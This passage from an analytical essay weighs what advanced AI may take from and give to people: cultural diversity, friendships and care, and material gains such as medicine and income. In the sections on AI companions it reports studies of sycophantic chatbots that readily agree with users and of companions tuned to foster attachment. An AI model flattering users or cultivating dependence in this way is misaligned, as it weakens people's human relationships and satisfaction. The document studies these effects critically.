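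Lear takes this remark seriously. A Crow man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did could count as holding his position against an enemy. The old standards no longer applied to anything he could do, so he hadn't failed by them. People whose standards for a good life disappear in this way can't easily say how well they are doing, even if they are comfortable.

Something similar could happen to a man who has always measured himself by how well he provides for his family, if every family receives a large dividend. But the Crow had also lost most of their land, disease had killed many of them, and they had little choice about any of it. So we can't tell from their misery how bad it would be to lose old standards in a rich and free society. Plenty Coups encouraged young Crow to go to school, and hoped for a good way of life that he couldn't yet describe. Children who grew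 up with new standards might feel no loss, in which case most of this harm would fall on the generation that had to change.

### The cosmopolitan reply

Some philosophers think these arguments make cultures sound much more separate and settled than they are. Jeremy Waldron, in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, describes someone of Irish descent in San Francisco who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, meditates like a Buddhist and listens to Verdi, without feeling that he has betrayed who he is. Waldron agrees with Kymlicka that people need cultural materials to make choices, but he denies that the materials have to come from a single culture. He also warns that loyalty to a community can be dangerous, since it often involves old hatreds as well as customs.

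Kwame Anthony Appiah, who grew up in Ghana, points out that much of what people consider traditional West African dress uses prints that came from Java through Dutch traders in the nineteenth century. If somebody had protected West African clothing from foreign influence in 1800, this tradition wouldn't exist. He also thinks that people keep inventing new differences, such as slang, hairstyles and even religions, while old ones disappear. He objects to outsiders who tell others to stay authentic. A tradition exists for the people who follow it, so a weaver's daughter does nothing wrong if she prefers to be an accountant.

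This is a strong reply to anyone who treats all change as loss, or who thinks the valley's children should stay poor to preserve their language. It is weaker when people want a practice to continue but can't sustain it alone. In that case, the cosmopolitan can accept public support for bilingual schools, since nobody has to attend them.

Cosmopolitans also need distinct traditions to mix. The man in San Francisco could combine Verdi with Buddhist meditation because Italians and Asians had developed them separately. If everybody started from the suggestions of a few similar AI systems, there might be fewer new things to combine. Experiments can partly answer whether that is likely, and researchers have run some since 2024.

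### Experiments on sameness

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early and influential experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could get either one or up to five story ideas from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories 5.4% more novel when writers had access to one idea, and 8.1% more novel when they had access to up to five, than when they worked alone. Less creative writers gained the most.

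The stories also became more alike. Researchers measure this with software that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a 100-point scale of similarity, access to one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average story in its group. That is about 11% of the 8.1-point range covered by stories people wrote alone. With five ideas, the figure was about 9%. Each writer had reason to use the AI, even though it made the stories less varied as a group.

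In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestions were pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. The average similarity between an Indian's piece and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, where 1 means the two pieces have identical embeddings (numerical representations of text).

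The researchers also trained a simple program to predict whether a writer was Indian or American. It was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, and always guessing the more common nationality in each group would have scored 55%. Indians who described Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those who used AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

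These results are probably less certain than they appear. The researchers compared almost 7,000 pairs of essays as though each pair were independent, but the same 118 people wrote all the essays. Only 24 Indians wrote without AI. A shift towards American style is still plausible, because with AI the Indians' writing moved further towards the Americans' unaided writing than the Americans' moved towards the Indians', and grammar corrections didn't explain the shift.

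Experiments from 2026 suggest that a lot depends on how people use AI. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, to invent metaphors for things such as a boring class. When AI offered complete metaphors, average similarity rose from 0.421 to 0.457 among native speakers, and from 0.398 to 0.451 among the others. When people invented the metaphor and AI only helped to explain it, similarity hardly changed, at 0.426 and 0.409. (The work is a preprint that nobody has peer-reviewed.)

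In a larger study, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*) had 450 people propose scientific hypotheses and 1,800 write very short stories. One task was to explain why stars might be disappearing from the sky. People working alone suggested a drifting cloud, energy-stealing aliens, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the AI's answers all involved a sheet or wave of dark matter.

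Nguyen and colleagues define diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, the diversity of the whole group is

(1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

where H is the average difference between two unaided answers, A the difference between two AI-assisted ones, and M the difference between one of each. Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1, A is 0.6 and M is 0.95. If a tenth of people use AI, diversity falls by only about 1%. If half do, it falls by 12.5%, and if everyone does, by 40%. A small effect early on could therefore become much larger as more people adopt AI. But if AI-assisted answers are different enough from unaided ones, M is greater than H, and a moderate amount of AI use makes the group as a whole more varied.

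In a smaller study of hypotheses, people could choose whether to use AI, and between half and two-thirds did. If the diversity of a group working without AI is set at 1, diversity was 0.84 when users copied the AI's answer, 0.94 when they could edit its draft, and 1.05 when it gave them ideas and they did the writing. Each group had only about 50 people, so the last figure may not reflect a real increase.

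This seems to conflict with Dong and Yakura's finding that AI's ideas are what make people's work more alike. The conflict may be partly because a metaphor is only a few words long, so taking the AI's idea is nearly the same as copying its answer. The measures also differ. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the texts where AI had helped only with the explanation became more alike too. It seems safest to conclude that people's work becomes more similar when they keep more of what the AI wrote, and that no single stage of the work is always the cause.

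People who use AI can keep their writing more varied if they have a reason to. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran one experiment with 200 people writing stories and another with 400 writing advertisements for a camera. They promised some people a bonus for originality and others a bonus for quality. Among those using AI, the originality bonus led to more varied writing, though the effect was statistically significant only in the larger experiment. People offered this bonus kept consulting the AI but copied less of its text. Their writing was still less varied than that of people working without AI.

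Using several AI models can also help. In most of the settings Nguyen and colleagues tested, answers were more varied when people worked with a mixture of five models playing many different characters. Dong and Yakura are less hopeful about AI working alone. They had three models impersonate their participants, matching their age, education and first language, and the best model reached only about 75% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI.

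### From an afternoon to a century

The researchers mostly assigned people at random, so their experiments are good evidence that AI changes what people write in a single session, but much weaker evidence about culture over decades. Participants usually worked alone, for less than half an hour, for strangers who paid them. In real life, writers read one another, rebel against their teachers and get bored with what everyone else is doing.

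These reactions could make a small effect grow or disappear. If writing lost 2% of its variety every year, about 60% would remain after 25 years. If readers grew tired of the sameness and began to reward unusual work, the loss might stop after the first few years. The results of a short experiment would fit either outcome. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people's work remained similar even after they stopped using AI, so the effect may at least outlast a session.

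The experiments also cover only one way a practice can be lost. Nobody in them belonged to a choir that might close or spoke a language that might die out. Even Agarwal and colleagues studied how people described Diwali, not how they celebrated it. A man who accepts a bland sentence about sweets may still light lamps and worship Lakshmi with his family that evening. Finding out whether AI is changing the practice itself would require records of who takes part in it and who teaches it to whom.

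### When AI helps to keep a practice going

AI can also make small languages easier to use and learn. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences. About 2,500 people sent in more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster used the recordings to train software that transcribes Māori, which makes old interviews with native speakers much easier to search.

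Dong and Yakura also let non-native English speakers use the AI in either English or their first language. 84 of the 228 chose their first language, and the AI translated the result into English. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of the non-native speakers who used English. But participants chose their language themselves, so the two groups may have differed in some other way.

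Other projects recover what a lost practice produced. In early 2024, three researchers won a prize for using AI to read more than 2,000 characters of a papyrus scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had turned to charcoal in AD 79. Scholars gained a text they would otherwise never have read, but this did not revive the way of life of the ancient philosophers of the Bay of Naples.

The effect of AI on a living language is hard to separate from the effects of everything else people do to save it. The Māori revival owes a great deal to preschools that began opening in 1982, decades before Te Hiku Media had its software, where older speakers spoke Māori to the small children they looked after. Recordings and AI tutors can help a child who wants to learn, and they may matter most where few fluent speakers are left to teach. But the child still needs other people to talk to if she is to use Māori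 in daily life as well as study it.

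## What is lost when AI systems replace friends, partners and carers?

In a friendship, it matters who the other person is, whereas a child learning Māori can practise with almost anyone who speaks it. Suppose Ruth and Ana have had lunch together every Thursday for twenty years. An AI companion (a chatbot that people use for company) could already keep Ruth entertained over lunch. More advanced systems might also replace the husband who listens to her worries and the carer who helps her wash.

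A relational good such as friendship requires mutual concern as well as particular people. Ruth wants Ana's operation to go well even if Ruth gains nothing from it, and Ana would want the same for Ruth. Friendship also requires that each of them could have acted otherwise. Ana could have stopped coming to lunch years ago, so Ruth learns something from the fact that she still comes.

Paid care is partly a service and partly a personal relationship. A carer is paid to turn up, and other people could do her job. A machine might do much of her work, such as lifting a patient or reminding him to take his pills, as well as she does or better. But she may also stay ten minutes late because he is upset, and that means something to him because she could have gone home.

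### Shared identity and shared history

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick argues that people in love want to form a "we" with a particular person. They pool their well-being, so if Ruth's husband loses his job, she is worse off too, even apart from the lost income. They also pool some of their autonomy, so neither may decide alone to move to Canada. On his view, Ruth loses part of who she is if the marriage ends. The view explains why she wouldn't swap her husband for someone slightly kinder, but it fits marriages better than friendships kept up over Thursday lunches. It also makes it harder to see how she could care about her husband for his own sake, if his good is already part of hers.

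In a 2003 article, Kolodny bases the value of love on the history two people share. Suppose Ruth loves Ana. On Kolodny's view, Ruth's reason is the relationship itself, which she values for its own sake, and she can't have the same history with anyone else. If she loved Ana for her wit, she would have as much reason to love any equally witty woman, and less reason to love Ana if illness made her dull, and neither seems right.

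These accounts would lead a forecaster to estimate the size of a loss differently. If Kolodny is right, nobody can replace a twenty-year friendship in less than about twenty years. If Nozick is right, the worst losses are in a few very close relationships, and a count of someone's social contacts could miss them. Neither account helps much to explain what is missing for a boy who grows up with AI company and never makes a close friend, because he has no shared history or identity to lose. That requires a further claim, such as the objective list theorist's view that friendship is part of a good life.

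### Could an AI companion be a friend?

Many users treat their AI companion as a particular individual, even though the same model talks to millions of people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. It also describes how users of the companion app Replika reacted when the company removed erotic role-play in February 2023. To them, the company had changed somebody they knew, and their grief resembled grief for a human partner. Moderators of a forum for Replika users posted suicide hotline numbers.

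But people can feel that they have a history with an AI when they don't. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot for three weeks. Those who talked to a neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one, which readily agreed with them, felt increasingly understood, even though the researchers wiped its memory after every conversation. On Kolodny's account, the history itself matters, not the feeling of having one. A companion with a good memory would come closer to sharing a history, but if it has no experiences, only the person has lived through it.

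Mutual concern is harder for a system without experiences. Nothing can go well or badly for it, so Ruth can't do it any good, and it has no well-being for her to pool with her own. It might still act reliably for her benefit, which is worth having. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with first-year students which suggests that receiving support may not be enough. Students were more likely to return support when texting a person than when texting a chatbot. One of the researchers thinks the chance to give something back may be what AI companionship lacks.

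An AI companion also has little freedom to act differently. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how changing a single number could make the same chatbot warmer or colder. Ana's warmth also has causes she didn't choose, such as her upbringing, as defenders of AI friendship can point out. But nobody adjusted Ana to suit Ruth, and she would probably leave if Ruth treated her badly enough. Developers could build companions that sometimes disagree or end the relationship, though these might not sell. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to carry on with the sycophantic one.

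These answers would change if AI systems had experiences. Ruth could then benefit or harm her companion, and it could care what happened to her, so mutual concern would be possible. Both of them would have lived through their shared history. But if the company ran several copies with the same memories, it would be unclear which of them was her friend. Having experiences wouldn't make the companion free to leave, either. If the company had designed it to adore whoever paid the subscription, it would be rather like a servant who can't resign, and Ruth might be wronging it by enjoying its affection. A forecaster who predicts conscious companions therefore has to consider how well the companions' own lives would go.

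### Added company, replaced company and the people left behind

Talking to an AI can add to human company or replace it. If Ruth talks to a chatbot at three in the morning, when everyone she knows is asleep, she doesn't lose any time with people. But if she cancels Thursday lunch with Ana to talk to it, she loses that time with Ana, and Ana has nobody to eat with, even if Ana has never used AI.

Imagine a town of 100 people who each spend ten hours a week in one-to-one company. Twenty of them take up AI companions, and each spends three hours less with people who haven't. The users lose 60 hours in total, but so do the 80 non-users, which is 45 minutes each. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that users have 2¼ hours less company than non-users. If she takes this to be the whole effect, she will put the town's loss at 45 hours when it is really 120. (The loss would be smaller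 if the non-users started meeting one another instead.)

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worry that if many people withdrew from social life, communities would lose some of the trust and give-and-take that come from taking part in it. But they didn't measure the effect, and hardly anyone else seems to have tried. In their review, Luna Carmeno and colleagues classed 64% of the studies of AI and social cohesion as conceptual. To measure such an effect, researchers would probably have to give AI companions to some towns or groups of friends and not to others, and then survey everybody, including the people who never used one.

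### What the trials found

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, texting a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from about 34 to 27 among the 54 people who chatted with the AI, and from 38 to 31 among the 46 who texted a stranger. It rose from 41 to 46 among those who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the procedure, but the results were similar with them included. In a separate experiment, an AI companion also reduced loneliness over a week.

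These results are good evidence that chatting with an AI can comfort people who would otherwise be alone. They provide little evidence about replacing friends, because the human partner was an anonymous stranger. Another 32 people chatted with an AI they believed was human, and their loneliness fell by about ten points even though they hadn't met anybody. Loneliness scores therefore can't show whether someone has a friend.

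Over longer periods the benefits look smaller. In the texting experiment, texting a fellow student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the chatbot seemed to improve students' mood. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the students had briefly met their human partners face to face, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, although the people who chatted reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one and two weeks.

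In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. For the same amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. All the differences in loneliness were under 0.05 points on a four-point scale.

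Across all conditions, participants became a little less lonely and socialised a little less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. The trial can therefore show which kind of chatbot is better for people, but not whether using one is better than using none.

Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial in Britain, in which 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People whose chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship became more attached to it than people given a colder version, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their social and emotional health was no better. They also found their chatbot much more engaging at first, though this advantage shrank by 62% over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot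 more while liking it less.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which had 1,364 participants, suggests that AI can affect friendships without taking time away from them. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with a neutral one, though they spent about as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. A friend may disagree, be tired or want to talk about their own problems, and someone used to a chatbot that never does these things may find this harder to put up with. A forecaster who counted only hours spent together would miss this kind of loss.

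### Why heavy users are a poor guide

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This widely discussed result is weaker evidence than the comparisons between conditions, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum.

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, and that alone can produce a correlation between loneliness and heavy use. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and that 30% of lonely people but only 10% of the others become heavy users. Of the 140 heavy users, 60 (43%) are lonely, compared with 16% of everyone else. The chatbot looks harmful even though it hasn't affected anybody. If it then ended the loneliness of a fifth of the lonely heavy users, 34% of heavy users would still be lonely, so it would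 still look harmful despite having only helped.

Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring loneliness at the start, but people's lives also change during a study. A man whose wife leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and the chatbot needn't have caused either.

Longer studies have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. At that point, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots replace human company, but the researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. The results would look the same if people with few friends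 had kept using the app.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times. More social chatbot use predicted more loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. It seems fairly safe to say that disconnected people turn to chatbots. There is some evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier, but it comes only from the single question.

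### What happened when people stopped

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by taking AI away from people who already used it. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and installed a browser extension that blocked the main services. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversation topics they collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so these weren't people looking for an AI friend.

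Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who didn't. That would move a person of median loneliness to a point where roughly 54% of people are lonelier. Those who gave up AI also met more people in person and felt better supported, without spending noticeably less time working. Their general well-being didn't change significantly. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked AI. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after the experiment ended.

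One reason for caution is that participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made a special effort to see people. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6, which may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out but only 14% of the two-week group. People who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week couldn't take part, so the results may not apply to those who depend on it most.

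Still, this is the best evidence so far that AI can unintentionally replace human contact. Asking your mother for a recipe may be slow, but it also gets you talking to her. A forecaster who counts only the users of companion apps would miss this kind of loss. The experiment may also understate the effect on a whole society, because each participant stopped asking AI alone while their friends could continue. But the researchers didn't ask the relatives and colleagues how they felt about the extra questions, and some may not have wanted them.

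### People with nobody else

An AI companion would replace very little human company for an 84-year-old widower whose friends have died, who can't leave his flat and who sees a care worker for twenty minutes twice a day. If the companion makes his evenings less lonely, objecting that it isn't a real friend seems cruel, especially if he knows that and wants it anyway.

Researchers have mostly studied people unlike the widower. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had an average age of 40, and half of Zhang and colleagues' original sample were 27 or younger. De Freitas and colleagues report that earlier work on robot pets and similar technology had mixed results, and that some of the more promising ones were among older adults. Fang and colleagues found that older participants tended to end up more dependent on the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable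 Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, but they may well have been unhappy before they used one. None of this shows that the widower would be worse off with a companion. His dependence on it would matter most if the company changed the product or closed down.

Another objection to giving him an AI companion is that it takes away the pressure to provide something better. If every isolated resident has a companion, the council may decide that loneliness is under control and not fund visitors. Suppose a companion adds 2 points of well-being a week for each resident and regular visits add 10. Without companions, there is a 30% chance that the council will fund visits, so residents can expect 3 points on average. With companions, they get 2 points plus 10 more if the council still funds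 visits. They are better off on average unless companions reduce the chance of visits from 30% to below 10%. That could happen, but it is a large drop, and a man of 84 may not live long enough to benefit from a campaign for visits.

The objection is also a poor reason to withhold an AI companion from him, since that would keep him lonely to put pressure on other people. It is a much better reason for councils to record human visits separately and set a minimum for them that hours with an AI don't count towards.

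In a forecast like Plan A, where few people have jobs, millions would have time to visit isolated people. Human company need not be scarce then, though both sides of this argument assume it is. A visitor who first came out of duty could become a friend. But hardly anyone would need a carer's wage, so people who now do care work for the money might stop, and isolated people would depend on others wanting to visit.

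## How much are the material gains worth?

The 84-year-old widower is lonely mainly because his friends have died and he can't leave his flat. Medicine that kept his friends alive and let him walk down the stairs would do more for him than an AI companion or a council visitor. Advanced AI might produce such medicine, and might also end poverty and give people far more free time. Anyone who counts what people could lose has to count these gains too, some of which are gains in agency and relationships.

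### The case for the gains

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is probably the best-known statement of these hopes. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in them, though he says he mostly prefers to talk about risks. He assumes that companies have built AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He guesses what would happen over the following five to ten years if everything went right.

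Amodei's argument is most detailed for biology. He thinks that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, and often years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that biology is short of talent, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that AI could make them a hundred times as often, because experiments on cells, animals and people take time however clever the experimenter is. He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

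That would mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's and curing most mental illness. The forecast for cancer roughly fits existing trends. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% over a century, and Amodei thinks 95% is possible. His guess that people will live to about 150 has weaker support. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, and living to 150 would require slowing ageing itself.

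He is less confident about poverty. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a "dream scenario", poor countries would grow by 20% a year, which would raise output per person from $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, roughly China's level today. Half of this growth would come from the spread of new technology, and half from better economic decisions, perhaps by "AI finance ministers and central bankers". With the growth from technology alone, a country would reach about $5,200. A country wouldn't have to give up self-government to get the rest, because its government could keep the final say and follow good advice, but some of the gains may depend on how much people let AI decide.

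Amodei's companion essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with the dangers. He finds it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough to get there. The gains in the earlier essay therefore depend on people dealing with the dangers, and a forecaster should weight them by the chance that this happens.

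If advanced AI brings the forecast material gains, many people will have more control over their lives and more time with one another. A woman with Alzheimer's gradually loses the ability to plan her day, and later to recognise her husband, so preventing the disease would preserve much of her agency and her marriage. A labourer who spends nearly everything he earns on food can't afford to leave a bad employer or take the bus to see his brother. A widower's daughter who could give up one of her two jobs might visit him on Sundays. On the capabilities approach, these improvements matter in themselves, whether or not they make anyone happier. It would be misleading to treat health and income as separate from agency and relationships, though health and income don't by themselves give people a say in how their country is run.

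### What another dollar is worth

An extra $1,000 could pay a poor family's medical bills and school fees for a year, but a millionaire might not notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the more money people have, the less good another dollar does them. How quickly the value of an extra dollar falls greatly affects how much the growth in Plan A is worth.

Plan A's dividend rises 64-fold, from $25,000 to $1.6 million, which is six doublings. One common assumption is that utility, roughly how well off a person is, equals the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of utility, so for someone whose whole income is the dividend, going from $800,000 to $1.6 million is worth as much as going from $25,000 to $50,000.

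A second assumption is that utility equals −1/income. As income grows, utility rises towards zero but never reaches it, so the benefit from more money is limited. Someone with $25,000 is 1/25,000 below the limit. With $1.6 million they are 1/1,600,000 below it, which is 64 times closer. The increase therefore gives them 63/64, or 98.4%, of the benefit they could get from any rise above $25,000, however large. Doubling someone's income cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter under this assumption, but only to half under the logarithm.

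Now take a farmer who lives on $1,000 a year and starts to receive the same dividend.

| Rise in yearly income | Doublings | Share of all possible further benefit, if utility is −1/income |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 to $1.6 million | 6.0 | 98.4% |
| $1,000 to $25,000 | 4.6 | 96.0% |
| $1,000 to $1.6 million | 10.6 | 99.9% |

If utility is logarithmic, the farmer gains less from reaching $25,000 than from rising from there to $1.6 million. If utility is −1/income, reaching $25,000 is worth about 24 times as much as the later rise. In that case, ending poverty is worth a great deal, but the later growth in Plan A could make up for very few losses of any other kind.

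The farmer might not get the dividend. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, countries other than the United States and China agree to follow the rules in return for benefits that include a share of the wealth. He says the plan doesn't strictly need this and calls it "a nice gesture". So if utility is −1/income, the most valuable part of the gains depends on a provision that the plan's main participants could drop.

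The farmer needs fast growth, though he doesn't need $1.6 million. Going from $1,000 to $25,000 would take more than 160 years at 2% annual growth, 34 years at 10%, and about 18 years at 20%.

### What surveys find about income and happiness

Surveys give some idea of which assumption is closer to the truth. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) reported that the average rating people in a country give their lives as a whole rises by a similar amount each time income per person doubles, which fits the logarithm. But when they analyzed more than 450,000 survey responses about how Americans had felt the day before, they found no further improvement above an income of about $75,000 a year.

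In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, however, Killingsworth (2021) found that happiness rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day, to say how they felt at that moment.

The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with a third psychologist as referee. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found both patterns. Among fairly unhappy people (those at the 15th percentile of happiness for their income), the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 up to $100,000 and only 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21, and among the happiest people it became steeper. They suggest that beyond a certain income, money doesn't relieve miseries such as bereavement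 or depression. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they took the threshold from the older study instead of estimating it from the data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. The flattening among unhappy people is therefore less certain than the average pattern.

All these effects are small. Median happiness was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That difference in income is about four doublings, so each doubling goes with roughly 1¼ points. If the same rate held, the dividend's six doublings would add about 7½ points, and the farmer's 10.6 doublings would add about 13.

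Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect on people's mood as a weekend, and less than a third of the effect of a headache. The dividend quadruples three times, so by this measure the whole increase would improve someone's mood less than curing a headache would. But being married had only half the effect of the fourfold difference in income, so the figures don't show that relationships matter more than money.

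These projections deserve little trust. Nearly half of the six doublings happen above $250,000, where there are few people to survey. A curve that follows the logarithm up to $500,000 and then goes flat would fit most of the same data. The surveys also compare different people at one time, and rich people differ from poor people in more than money. *The increasing cost of happiness* mentions a study in which people who had a major financial gain judged their lives to be considerably better, but their everyday moods hardly changed. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites American and German research that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

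The dividend may also be worth less because everybody would receive it at once. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans on average hadn't become happier as the country grew richer. People may care about having more than their neighbours, which growth can't give to everyone. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 with data from many more countries, finding that satisfaction tends to rise with growth. They also found that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones, by about as much as income differences within a country would suggest. Easterlin answered that the link with growth disappears over periods of ten years or more.

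The dispute continues, partly because few countries have asked the same survey question for long enough to settle it. If half of the 7½ points came from being richer than other people, a dividend for everyone would add less than four. In *Income and Well-Being*, Yu and Chen (2016) tried to separate the effects of absolute income and income relative to others among 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher absolute and relative income were both associated with less negative emotion, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive emotion. This suggests that general prosperity reduces negative emotion more than it increases positive emotion. Stevenson found no relationship between income and reported purpose.

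Happiness surveys leave out the very large gain of a longer life, because they record how people feel on a given day and not how many days they live. If two people both average 65 points out of 100, their scores are the same even if one dies at 75 and the other lives twice as long, to 150.

### What stays scarce

Suppose 100 households want the ten houses on a lake, and the richest ten have them. If every income rises 64-fold, the same ten households can still outbid the rest, and the houses just cost more. Economists call goods like these positional, because who gets them depends on how people rank against others. Other examples are a penthouse in Manhattan and a place at the most admired school.

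Competition for positional goods, such as status, stays zero-sum however rich people get. Some other things can't be shared out, such as a holy site that two religions claim. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises AI companies' leaders for rarely discussing these conflicts. The standard proposal for things that can't be shared is a lottery, but it is unclear who would run it and make the losers accept the result. Some writers hope that abundance will make people more cooperative, but that depends on most people caring more about what they have than about where they rank.

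Location might matter less if nobody had to live near a job. Status is easier to spread around than lakeside land, since a town can admire different people for singing, gardening or coaching children. Frey expects abundance to redirect competition for status without ending it, and thinks societies should recognize a wider range of contributions. Political influence is harder to expand, since one person's share can grow only if someone else's shrinks.

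Your recovery from cancer is worth just as much to you if your neighbour recovers too. The same is true of having enough to eat, so the case for the gains is much safer when it rests on health and ending poverty than when it rests on very high incomes, whose value depends more on how they compare with other people's.

### What waiting costs

If AI could prevent most deaths, delaying it would lead to more deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day.

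In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives and goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and people live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

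The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 extra years, it would fall to 33%. With Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan, a 30-year-old would have 120 years ahead, and the threshold would be 67%. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

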